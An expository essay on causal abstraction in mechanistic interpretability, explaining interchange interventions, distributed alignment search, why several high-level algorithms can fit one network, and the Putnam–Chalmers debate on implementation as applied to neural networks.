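# When a high-level causal model of a neural network is the right description of its computation

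## Causal models, interventions and abstraction

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A neural network is a system of numerical units arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of units in the previous layer and applies a simple function to it, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. Anyone with a copy of the network can inspect its weights and its intermediate values, called activations, and can change an activation during a run to see how the output changes. But a person cannot tell from these numbers alone what procedure the network follows, so researchers propose a small algorithm with a few meaningful steps and try to show that the network carries it out.

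Evidence that a network implements an algorithm usually comes from intervention. A researcher changes something inside the network, makes the corresponding change in the algorithm, and compares the results. If they match over many such changes, the researcher concludes that the algorithm describes what the network computes. This inference rests on the theory of causal abstraction, which concerns when a coarse causal description of a system is consistent with a detailed one. The same question arises when we describe molecules in terms of temperature, or neurons in terms of beliefs. Philosophers had earlier debated a related question, what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation, and Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that the simplest answers make implementation trivial.

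### The hierarchical equality task

A single task can illustrate most of the definitions. A subject sees two pairs of objects, each either matching (the two objects are the same) or not, and judges whether the pairs are alike in this respect. The answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no if only one matches. Psychologists call this task hierarchical equality and use it to test for abstract reasoning, because the answer depends on a relation between relations. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) review evidence that humans and chimpanzees succeed at the task, while other primates and pigeons have not shown success. Some theorists thought the task required a kind of symbolic architecture that neural networks lack.

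The obvious algorithm has three steps. Compare the first two objects, compare the last two, then compare the results. To put this as a causal model, let each object be 0 or 1 and write same(a, b) for the function that returns 1 if a and b are equal and 0 if they are not. The model has four input variables, A1 to A4, and three further variables with these rules:

- B1 = same(A1, A2)
- B2 = same(A3, A4)
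- C = same(B1, B2)

A causal model is a pair M = (V, F). V is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, and F gives each variable a rule that fixes its value from the values of other variables. Running the model means starting from the inputs and applying the rules in order. On input (0,0,1,0) the first pair matches and the second does not, so B1 = 1, B2 = 0 and C = 0.

An intervention on B1 replaces its rule, B1 = same(A1, A2), with a constant and leaves every other rule unchanged. Setting B1 to 0 on the same input gives C = same(0, 0) = 1. The first two objects are still equal, but B1 no longer depends on them, and C is computed from B1's new value. Unlike a table of inputs and outputs, a causal model also determines what would happen under changes that no input could produce. Run(M, i) denotes the complete list of values that M's variables take under intervention i. Supplying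 an input is also an intervention, one that sets the variables A1 through A4.

### A network built to fit the algorithm

A neural network is already a causal model in this sense, with units for variables and weighted sums for rules. Geiger and colleagues build one by hand for this task. It has thirteen units: four inputs x1 to x4, two hidden layers of four units each (here h1 to h4 and g1 to g4), and an output y. The only nonlinear ingredient is the function ReLU(n) = max(0, n), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplied out, the weights give these rules:

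- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4) and h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)
- g1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4) and g2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)
- g3 = ReLU(h1 + h2) and g4 = ReLU(h3 + h4)
- y = ReLU(g1 + g2 − 0.99·g3 − 0.99·g4)

With inputs of 0 and 1, h1 and h2 are both 0 when the first pair matches, and exactly one is 1 otherwise. The units h3 and h4 do the same for the second pair. In the next layer, g1 and g2 detect an imbalance between the pairs, while g3 and g4 pass on the two sums. An output of 0 counts as "yes" (C = 1) and anything above 0 as "no" (C = 0). Each pair either matches or does not, so there are only four cases.

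| First pair | Second pair | g1, g2, g3, g4 | Sum before the last ReLU | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| different | same | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| same | different | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| different | different | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1.98 | 0 | 1 |

The minus signs on the last two weights are necessary because, with +0.99 in their place, two mismatched pairs would give y = 1.98 and the wrong answer. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger network of the same design in which the corresponding terms carry the factor −(1 − ε), so ε is 0.01 here. The restriction of inputs to 0 and 1 also matters, because with arbitrary real inputs the network would give the wrong answer whenever both pairs differed but one difference was more than 199 times the other. The imbalance between the differences would then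 exceed the sum of the two subtracted terms.

To compare the network with the algorithm, we have to specify which of their parts correspond. Each input xi corresponds to Ai, and the output y corresponds to C. B1 corresponds to the pair of hidden units h1 and h2, and is 1 if their values are equal and 0 otherwise. B2 corresponds to h3 and h4 in the same way. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the algorithm.

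On the base input (0,0,1,0), the first hidden layer is also (0,0,1,0), by coincidence, and the output is 0.01, so C = 0. Suppose we now set h1 and h2 to (1,0), the values they take on any input whose first pair is (1,0), and leave h3 and h4 alone. The first hidden layer becomes (1,0,1,0), the second becomes (0,0,1,1), the final sum is −1.98, and y is 0. The network's answer flips from no to yes, although its input has not changed. The matching change in the algorithm sets B1 to 0, so C becomes same(0, 0) = 1.

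### Two routes that must meet

That comparison is an instance of a general condition, which requires two ways of getting from a change in the network to a complete state of the algorithm to agree. The first is to make the change in the network, run the network, and translate the resulting state into a state of the algorithm. The second is to translate the change, make it in the algorithm, and run the algorithm. In the example, the first way gives a network with inputs (0,0,1,0), first hidden layer (1,0,1,0) and output 0, which translates to A = (0,0,1,0), B1 = 0, B2 = 0, C = 1. The second way starts from "set B1 to 0" and gives the same seven values.

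In symbols, let L be the low-level model and M the high-level one. Let τ translate states of L into states of M, and let ω translate interventions on L into interventions on M. The condition is

τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(M, ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, introduced it, in a version for probability distributions, and called a model that meets it an exact transformation of the other. They wanted to know when two causal models at different levels of detail can count as models of the same system, and they illustrated the danger with a case from medicine. Researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and their trials contradicted one another. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the heart. Two diets can therefore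 raise the total by the same amount, one through LDL and one through HDL, and do opposite things to patients. No rule for "what happens when total cholesterol goes up" can be consistent with the finer model, because the answer depends on a difference that the sum throws away.

The condition is too easy to meet if τ and ω can be chosen freely. Beckers and Halpern (2018) show this with small examples in *Abstracting Causal Models*. In one model, X2 copies X1. In another, X1 and X2 each depend only on their own outside influence. The only intervention allowed on the first model is to set X1, and the only one allowed on the second is to set both variables to the same value. If τ leaves states unchanged and ω pairs "set X1 to 0" with "set both to 0", and likewise for 1, then each model is an exact transformation of the other, even though X1 causes X2 only in the first. In a more extreme example,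 two completely unrelated models meet the condition because no interventions are allowed and all the probability is on a single background condition.

The first case went wrong because τ treated the two models' variables as identical, while ω translated an intervention on one variable into an intervention on two. Beckers and Halpern fixed this by letting τ determine ω and by requiring that every high-level state correspond to some low-level one. Their strictest notion, constructive abstraction, also requires that the high-level variables come from separate groups of low-level variables. They expected it to be the most useful in practice. That expectation has held up, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), a mathematical treatment, calls it perhaps the paradigmatic notion for the field.

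A constructive abstraction assigns each high-level variable X a group of low-level variables. The groups do not overlap, and some low-level variables may belong to none. Each X also has a map π_X from the joint values of its group to the values of X. Together, these maps define τ. They also define ω, which translates an intervention that sets a whole group to some values into one that sets X to the corresponding value under π_X. M is a constructive abstraction of L if, for every intervention ω covers, intervening on L and then applying τ gives the same result as translating the intervention with ω and then applying it to M.

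In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues show that any such assignment breaks down into three operations, all of which apply to the hand-built network. The first removes the variables that belong to no group, here g1 to g4, so that y depends directly on the first hidden layer. The second merges the variables within each group, so that h1 and h2 become one variable whose values are pairs of numbers. The third merges values. The pairs (1,0) and (0,1) both become B1 = 0, so the algorithm no longer represents which of two unequal objects was larger. Losing this distinction doesn't affect the later units, which use only the sum h1 + h2, so the grouping works, unlike total cholesterol.

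### Interchange interventions and their score

The value (1,0) in the worked example came from a run on another input. Interventions that use such values are called interchange interventions. One runs the network on a base input but sets some internal variables to the values they take on a second input, the source. Interpretability researchers also call this activation patching. The matching change in the algorithm is to set B1 to its value on the same source, so one can generate matched pairs of interventions without writing out π for the hidden units.

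A less obvious reason for keeping to values that occur in real runs is that the abstraction can fail on other values. On inputs of 0 and 1, the units h1 and h2 are never both 1. If someone sets them to (1,1) anyway, the map as stated would give B1 = 1, "the first pair matches", because the two values are equal. But the network uses their sum, which is now 2. With a matching second pair, the output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, a "no", where the algorithm gives "yes". The abstraction therefore fails at (1,1) if the map extends to it. Geiger and colleagues let the maps be partial, meaning undefined for some values, and note that constructive abstraction then concerns interventions constrained by what happens on actual inputs. A claim of agreement must therefore state the range of interventions it covers.

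Within that range, the hand-built network always agrees with the algorithm. The 16 inputs give 256 combinations of base and source for B1, another 256 for B2, and 4,096 combinations of a base and two sources when both variables change at once. Running them all is unnecessary because the output depends only on the sums h1 + h2 and h3 + h4. Each sum is 0 or 1 in every real run, so there are only four possible pairs of values, and the table above covers them.

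For networks that nobody designed, perfect agreement is rare, and researchers report a score. Interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of tested interchange interventions after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. If P is the distribution from which the tester draws interventions, then

IIA = the probability, for i drawn from P, that C in τ(Run(L, i)) equals C in Run(M, ω(i)).

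If every source is identical to its base, the interventions change no values and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task. IIA compares only outputs. The two-routes condition is stricter because it also requires agreement on B1 and B2.

An incorrect placement can still score well above chance. Suppose a researcher ties B1 to h1 alone and leaves out h2. Take the base (0,0,0,0) and the source (0,1,0,0). In the algorithm, the swap changes B1 from 1 to 0, and C changes with it. In the network, h1 is 0 on both inputs, so the swap changes nothing and the answer stays yes. Because h1 is 0 both when the first pair matches and when it is (0,1), no function of h1 alone can give the value of B1. Yet the network and the algorithm agree on 176 of the 256 combinations, an IIA of 0.69, compared with the 0.5 one would expect from guessing on a two-valued output. How to interpret such intermediate scores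 is a separate problem.

### Finding variables in a trained network

Training seldom produces anything as tidy as h1 and h2. It tends to spread each piece of information over many units and to give each unit a part in several pieces, as connectionist researchers pointed out in the 1980s. Grouping units then fails even where the structure one is looking for is there. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Their network computes "p and q" from two inputs x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

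- first unit = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2
- second unit = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

The network adds the two units' values, subtracts 1.8, and answers "true" if the result is positive. It is right on all four inputs. If we match the first unit to p and the second to q, we can run an interchange intervention on the first unit with base (0,1) and source (1,1). In the algorithm, p becomes true and q is already true, so the answer should be "true". In the network, the first unit takes its source value of 0.60 and the second keeps its base value of 0.94. The result is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network answers "false".

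The network contains all the information, but the researcher has read it along the wrong axes. Rotating the two hidden values back by 20 degrees recovers x1 and x2 exactly. If the researcher then swaps the first coordinate and rotates forward again, the hidden units become 0.60 and 1.28, the total becomes 0.08, and the answer is "true". An invertible re-description of activations, such as this rotation, is an alignment map (some authors call it a translation). Because it is invertible, it discards nothing, and any loss of detail comes afterwards, when the grouping begins. Geiger and colleagues use this two-stage procedure to define implementation. Under their definition, a system implements a computation if the computation is a constructive abstraction of the system after some permitted alignment map has been applied.

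With two units one can guess the angle. With hundreds one has to search, and distributed alignment search (DAS) does so by gradient descent, the same step-by-step adjustment that trains networks in the first place. The researcher picks a high-level model, a layer of the network, and a number of dimensions for each high-level variable. DAS then starts from some rotation R of the layer's activations and tries many interchange interventions in the rotated coordinates. For one high-level variable, each intervention replaces the layer's activations h(base) with

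R⁻¹( part of R(h(base)) outside the variable's dimensions + part of R(h(source)) inside them ).

For each intervention, the high-level model supplies the output that should result, and the loss measures how far the network's output is from it. Gradient descent changes R to reduce that loss. The network and the high-level model stay frozen, so DAS learns only which subspaces of the network's activations to intervene on. But the training targets come from the hypothesis being tested, and in effect, training increases IIA.

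DAS did well on hierarchical equality. Geiger and colleagues trained three-layer ReLU networks on the task, with random vectors for objects, until they were perfectly accurate even on unseen objects. In the first layer of a network with 16 units per layer, DAS found a rotation with an IIA of 1.00 for the model with both B1 and B2, with eight dimensions for each variable. A brute-force search through groups of unrotated units reached 0.60 at best, and the unrotated placement closest to the DAS solution reached 0.73. The DAS score fell to 0.57 in the second layer and 0.50 in the third, presumably because the network had already combined the two comparisons by then. These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to fit the rotation.

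The same paper also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which perform the task at chance, to see whether such a flexible search could find structure in anything. DAS could not raise IIA in small networks, but IIA rose as the hidden layer grew to be orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. The paper presents this as a check that DAS cannot create new behaviour from random structure, which is fair for networks of ordinary proportions. But the rise in the oversized networks also means that a high IIA depends in part on the size of the space DAS can search.

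### What perfect agreement establishes

If IIA is 1.00 and the inner variables also agree, the high-level model correctly predicts how the network would have answered under any change to B1, at least over the tested range. The alignment also gives a way to change B1 while leaving B2 alone. Correct behaviour on ordinary inputs guarantees neither of these, as the "p and q" network shows when its units are considered one at a time.

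More than one high-level model can agree with the same network. In the DAS experiments, a second model, which represents whether the first pair matches but has no variable for the second pair, tied with the full algorithm at 0.99 in one setting. Agreement on one set of inputs also does not guarantee agreement on others, since a search may find a variable that exists only on the inputs used to find it. Finally, the result always depends on which alignment maps are allowed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, any network fits any algorithm if the maps are unrestricted.

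Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept even this. They think a minimal notion of implementation is worth having, and that the unrestricted cases meet it but lack explanatory value. Others will feel that a network that fits every algorithm in this sense does not really carry out most of them. Either way, if several high-level models match one network under every intervention tested, we need a criterion beyond that agreement to decide which of them, if any, is the right description of its computation.

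## How one network can fit several high-level models

Two high-level models that both reach an IIA of 1.00 on the same network may be compatible. They can differ in which algorithm they describe, where in the network they place it, or how much detail they include, and not all of these differences are disagreements about the network.

Two high-level models may differ only in where they place a variable in the network. Suppose a network computes in one layer whether the first pair matches and copies the result to the next layer. B1, the variable for that result, then fits in either layer, and the two placements don't conflict because they describe the same variable at successive steps. But suppose the network stores the result twice within one layer, and later units use both copies. Two researchers who assign B1 to different copies then expect different outputs when only one copy changes, and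 at most one of them can be right.

Two high-level models can also conflict because they are different algorithms for the same function, and merging or dropping steps doesn't turn one into the other. For example, exclusive or (XOR) returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm computes "at least one input is 1" (OR) and "both inputs are 1" (AND), and returns 1 if OR is true and AND is false. Another computes "only the first input is 1" and "only the second input is 1", and returns 1 if either is true. The two algorithms have the same number of steps, but a layer that keeps only OR and AND loses the difference between the inputs (0,1) and (1,0), which the second algorithm needs.

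Finally, one model may refine another. The smaller model that tied with the full algorithm for hierarchical equality is that algorithm with B2 left out. Anyone who accepts the full algorithm must therefore accept the smaller model too, and the choice between them is about how much detail to include.

### Counting every candidate in a small network

To find out how often several models fit one network, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) tried every candidate model on networks small enough to allow it. Their first example is a network trained on XOR, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. They searched it in two ways, which correspond to the two main strategies in interpretability research.

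The circuit-first strategy starts by finding a circuit, a subset of the network's neurons and connections that can do the task. Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and called a circuit perfect if it still computed XOR without error. They then interpreted each perfect circuit layer by layer. For each neuron, they looked for a cut-off that divides its activations into 0 and 1, and named the logic gate that the neuron then computes from the neurons before it. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in all.

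In the algorithm-first strategy, researchers start with a formula for XOR and look for neurons that could carry its intermediate steps. A mapping from steps to neurons is perfect if interchange interventions on every step give an IIA of 1. Méloux and colleagues tried only two formulas on this network and kept only minimal mappings, which excludes some that overlap with others. Both formulas fitted the network, and together they had 159 perfect minimal mappings.

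When the researchers repeated the searches on simple logic gates and widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. They excluded networks in which a search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The larger circuit counts are lower bounds because the researchers had to skip circuits that used most of the network.

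Training one network on several gates at once had the opposite effect. In networks with three neurons per hidden layer, the number of explanations per gate fell significantly as the number of gates rose from one to four, then showed no clear change. The number probably fell because a network that computes more gates has less spare capacity. Training to a lower error reduced the number only slightly. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations, so imprecise training isn't the only cause of multiple explanations.

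### How many of the candidates are rivals?

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they concern the same behaviour and come from the same strategy, but propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. Under this broad definition, a variable and its copy in the next layer are incompatible, and so are a model and its refinement. But they excluded some trivial variants, such as circuit readings that differ only in swapping the labels 0 and 1. An appendix lists the results for a second XOR network of the same shape in enough detail to check the remaining explanations.

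For that network they tested 56 formulas, and four of them fitted. Two of the four are

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- not ((A and B) or not (A or B))

Interventions eliminated 52 of the 56 formulas. Two of the remaining four are the same formula with the intermediate labels swapped. Where one has a step "A or B", the other has "not (A or B)", and their mappings use the same neurons. The other two are also relabelled versions of each other. They compute XOR in the same way as the first two, then combine the result with "A or B" again, which changes nothing. The four formulas are therefore one algorithm and a version of it with a redundant step. Across networks with three neurons per hidden layer, an average of 2.7 algorithms fitted, and the number of distinct ones may well be smaller.

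The disagreement about placement is harder to dismiss. In the shortest formula's mappings, AND is in the second neuron of the first hidden layer, but OR can be in either the first or the third. Both placements have a perfect score, yet they imply different outputs for some states of the network. Suppose the first neuron has its value from input (0,0) and the other two have their values from (1,0). If OR is in the first neuron, this is the state we get by running (1,0) and replacing only OR with its value from (0,0). OR and AND are then both 0, so the output should be 0. If OR is in the third neuron, we get the same state by running (0,0) and replacing both OR and AND with their values from (1,0). OR is then 1 and AND is 0, so the output should be 1.

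The network gives only one output in this state, so the two placements cannot both be right. Both can still score perfectly because IIA, as Méloux and colleagues define it, changes one variable at a time and so never includes the double swap. Because each placement succeeds on single swaps, the other must fail a double swap. This argument does not apply to assigning OR to both neurons together. For this network, a stricter test that included double swaps would therefore rule out both apparent rivals.

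The circuit-first counts are even weaker evidence that one network fits many different models. The appendix lists all 24 readings of one circuit. Each hidden neuron in that circuit has three bands of activation: one for (0,0), one for the two mixed inputs, and one for (1,1). But the readings allow only 0 and 1, so each reading must merge two of the bands, and only six ways of doing this work. A description with three-valued variables would contain all six as coarser versions. The other differences are between gates that give the same output on every input they actually receive. For example, the output gate can be "not A" or "B but not A", where A and B are the two neurons before it. These gates differ only if A and B are both 0, which no input produces. An interchange intervention could produce that state and distinguish the gates, but the circuit-first strategy checks its readings only on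 ordinary runs.

The count also includes circuits with unnecessary parts. If a circuit still works with one more harmless connection, the larger circuit counts too, so the count grows with network size partly because there are more ways to include idle parts. The explanation still isn't unique, but 45,543 is a poor measure of how many different accounts of the computation there are.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that we can just choose the smallest candidate. They question dismissing an entirely different explanation because it has one more node, and they report that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. In the XOR example, preferring short formulas removes the redundant step but does not determine where OR is, since either placement uses one neuron.

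### From logic gates to language models

In the same paper, Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network on images of handwritten zeros and ones. It has 784 inputs and two layers of 128 neurons, followed by narrow layers of three, three, three and one. They could not enumerate circuits in the wide part, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in the narrow part. Any valid circuit in the wide part can continue into any of these, so the full network has at least 3,209 valid circuits if it has any. This argument is sound for circuits, but the part they searched is about the size of their toy networks, and they did not count algorithms there. They accept that toy results may not carry over to language models, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

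Later work suggests that it doesn't disappear for circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on a standard task: completing a sentence with the right one of two names. The researchers searched for a small set of connections that does the task with all other connections set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and with either one the model produced the right name every time. They shared 96 connections, 4.1% of the distinct connections in the two sets. Across 20 such searches, only 11 of the 7,382 connections that appeared in any set appeared in all of them.

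This variety depends partly on how much of the model's output a circuit has to reproduce, since many different parts of a model can get a two-way choice right. Using a different search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits that only had to choose the right name with circuits that had to match the model's probabilities over its whole vocabulary. The least similar pair overlapped by 6% in the first group and 34% in the second.

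Different circuits can implement the same algorithm. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of words by copying, and the researchers varied how common the words were. They ran each extraction three times on fresh samples. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the connections recurred in all three runs, but the circuits worked about equally well on one another's data.

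To test whether common and rare words had separate mechanisms, Makou and colleagues started with the connections that appeared for all five word samples and added those that appeared for at least three. The shared connections alone were less accurate than the full circuits, and the additions closed at least 99% of that gap in the four larger models. When the researchers swapped internal activations between runs on common and rare words, the output followed the run that supplied the activations at least 94% of the time. The same methods detected a difference in small models trained to follow two rules that relied on different components. This suggests that the methods can find separate mechanisms, and that the varied circuits for copying are different selections from one mechanism. The study covers only one kind of variation, and its transfer tests could have missed very small effects.

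Some of the variety is estimation error. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) found that a component's measured effect varies a lot from input to input, and that small changes in the data or settings can yield very different circuits. The circuits found also depend on the choice of unit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large components recur across examples of a task and hardly differ between tasks, while circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples.

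A small test by Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, suggests that the model's confidence also matters. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each of a set of two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Replacing their activations with those from the question about the first step usually changed the answer to that of the first step, in this case from Scar to Simba. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Non-overlapping subsets could each change the answer in 3 of 10 questions for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for a third. This happened in 13 of 15 cases where the model had only a modest preference for its answer, but in 4 of 13 where the preference was strong. The pattern is plausible, since more sets of neurons should be able to overturn a modest preference, but it is only suggestive because Yavuz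 chose the dividing line between modest and strong after seeing some of the data.

These studies examine which parts of a language model can do or change something. None of them lists the algorithms that fit the model, whereas Méloux and colleagues did this for logic gates. For questions about algorithms, a case where researchers distinguished between two definite candidates is more useful.

### How Llama adds months

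A language model asked which month comes six months after August could get to February in at least two ways. It could move six places round a circle of twelve months, which is direct modular addition, or it could number August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February. Both methods always give the same answer. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) investigated which method Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, uses for months, weekdays and hours. Direct modular addition was a natural guess because earlier researchers had found that language models represent months and weekdays in a circle, and that small networks trained on modular addition use periodic representations.

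They first used DAS to locate the variables. At the last position of the prompt, they could separately swap the starting month (93% IIA) and the offset (98%) just before the block of neurons in layer 18, and swap the answer (85%) just after it. The figures for weekdays and hours were all 94% or higher. So the block in layer 18 seems to combine the two inputs. But these results fit both algorithms, because both take a month and an offset and produce a month.

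The algorithms differ in how they handle sums such as 9 and 21, which both lead to September. A network that adds first must represent 9 and 21 differently at some stage, while one that does modular addition directly need not. Swapping activations between questions about months is a poor test of which algorithm the network uses, because a high-level model may merge 9 and 21 if both give the same answer. Feucht and colleagues therefore took the activations in the relevant subspace from a run on "six months after August" and put them into a run on an ordinary addition prompt of the form "a+b=", where 9 and 21 are different answers.

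The model then produced the sum, such as 14, in over 60% of cases. This figure includes answers exactly 100 too large, such as 114, which the researchers suggest may occur because months never require a hundreds digit. Sums of 9 and 21 led to different numbers, and the swap never raised the probability of a month's name. The swap also worked on questions the model had answered wrongly. For prompts such as "twenty months after October", the correct sum (30 here) appeared in 63% of interventions, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the result to a month.

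The reverse swap also worked. With activations from "6+8=" swapped in, the model answered a question about months with February. On each of the three cyclic tasks, it gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time, and on months it did so about as often as it answers such questions correctly without a swap.

The model's ordinary errors are also evidence for addition. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of those whose sum was greater than 12. On a circle, the step from December to January is like any other, so a circular calculation would not by itself explain this drop. The researchers detected a circle of months at the position of the starting month, but they could not reliably find one at the final position until layers 22 to 25, well after the answer had begun to emerge.

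They then looked for the neurons that do the adding. Twenty-eight of the neurons in the layer-18 block (about 0.2%) wrote strongly to the subspace that DAS had found for the answer to addition problems. Nearly all the neurons that met the same standard for months, weekdays or hours were among these 28. The table gives the model's accuracy when the researchers set parts of the block to zero. For the cyclic tasks, it covers offsets of up to one full cycle.

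| Task | Intact model | All but the 28 neurons at zero | The 28 neurons at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% |
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% |

The case for months and hours is strong. If the model did modular addition directly, there would be no reason to expect activations from a question about months to contain the number 14, let alone for an addition prompt to reveal it. The case for weekdays is weaker, because Feucht and colleagues had to number Monday as 5 instead of 1 to make the swaps fit. They chose this shift after seeing the results, and they say they do not understand how the model numbers the days. They also did not work out how the model turns 14 into February, and they studied only one model.

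The computation also has a finer description than addition. The 28 neurons fall into groups that respond with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group represents the sum up to multiples of its period. The period-10 group, for instance, responds alike to sums of 4 and 14. The researchers fitted directions with these periods only on addition prompts, then used them to push the model towards a chosen sum on the cyclic questions. Its answers shifted accordingly on average, but the push had to be ten times its natural strength and failed on some prompts. This account explains how the network carries out the step "add the two numbers", so it refines the addition model rather than competing with it.

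Direct modular addition is a competing model, at least if it includes the claim that layer 18 holds only a position in the cycle. Feucht and colleagues could reject that claim because their swaps used linear subspaces and extended to a second task. With unrestricted alignment maps, direct modular addition would also fit the network, by the theorem of Sutter and colleagues.

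## Which mappings from network to model should be allowed

Researchers have to decide which alignment maps to allow before they can use an experiment to distinguish between two algorithms. Philosophers of mind faced much the same decision when they argued about whether a rock could run a computer program.

### Rocks and walls

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam claimed that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule that fixes which state follows each one. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the proof using a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and a machine that alternates between states A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings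 keeps changing it. Chalmers divides the seven minutes into seven intervals and calls the rock's physical states in them s1 to s7. He then defines a as "in s1, s3, s5 or s7" and b as "in s2, s4 or s6". The rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the machine goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. The same method works for any other machine of this kind. Shagrir's *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* recounts a similar claim from 1992, when John Searle wrote that the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar.

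If this were right, we would learn nothing about a brain from hearing that it implements some computation, since a rock would implement the same one.

Chalmers replied that the rock matches the machine only by accident, on one run. If the machine's rule takes A to B, a real implementation must move to a state corresponding to B whenever it is in a state corresponding to A. But if the rock's surroundings had been slightly different at 12:03, the rock might have gone into some other state. The match must also cover machine states that the run never reaches. Suppose the rule takes C to D, and the run never reaches C. A real implementation must still have physical states that correspond to C, and it would have to move from any of them to a state corresponding to D. Putnam's construction maps no physical state to C.

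But Chalmers then showed that an object with a clock and a dial avoids both objections. The clock is a part that goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and the dial is a part that stays in whichever of its many positions someone puts it. We can map the successive clock states with the dial at 1 to the machine's actual run, those with the dial at 2 to the run that would start from C, and so on until every state of the machine has a counterpart. The transitions are then reliable and cover states that the actual run does not reach. Most physical objects probably contain parts that can serve as a clock and a dial, so reliable transitions are not enough to make implementation a serious requirement.

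The construction succeeds because the states of such a machine have no inner structure. Chalmers (1994), in *On implementing a computation*, worked instead with combinatorial-state automata, whose states have several components. To implement one, an object needs a separate part for each component, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. For hierarchical equality, one part would have to hold B1 and another B2, and changing either would have to change the answer as the algorithm specifies, whatever the state of the other. Chalmers argued that few systems meet this requirement. Shagrir points out that even on this account, one system can implement several automata at once.

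Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejects the appeal to what would have happened. He defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited time every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run (the series of states it actually goes through). This objection has little force for neural networks, because anyone with a copy of the network can make the changes that would remain hypothetical for a rock, and so has no reason to consider only the trace.

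### A theorem about neural networks

Causal abstraction already includes what Chalmers asked for. Interchange interventions test combinations of values that no ordinary run produces, and constructive abstraction requires a separate group of low-level variables for each high-level one. However, the alignment map supplies the variables that go into the groups. Sutter and colleagues prove that if this map can be any invertible function of a layer's activations, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

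1. One could list all the possible inputs one after another.
2. Different inputs produce different activations, in every layer.
3. For each possible answer, every layer has some setting of its activations that makes the network give that answer.
4. The network has enough layers to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, and enough units to give each variable one of its own and leave at least one spare in every layer.
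5. The network gives the correct answer on every input.

The theorem covers interventions that use values from actual runs, including runs that themselves contain such interventions. Its proof goes layer by layer, assigning one coordinate of the re-described activations to each high-level variable located in the layer and leaving at least one coordinate spare. The map gives each coordinate a different value for every state that can arise in the layer, so any one coordinate identifies the whole state. Such a map exists because there are more real numbers than inputs. The coordinate for B1 therefore encodes the entire input, not just whether the first pair matches. Someone with a full list of which values correspond to which inputs could use it to look up the input, and hence the value of B1 or any other variable.

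Suppose we now copy B1's coordinate from a source run into a base run. B1's coordinate then has the source's serial number, while the spare coordinate still has the base's. No ordinary run produces this mixture, so we can choose which activations it stands for. The mixture identifies both inputs, which together determine the algorithm's answer after the swap, so we choose activations that make the rest of the network give that answer. There are always enough activations to choose from, because a network is continuous and any activations that clearly produce an answer have uncountably many neighbours that produce it too.

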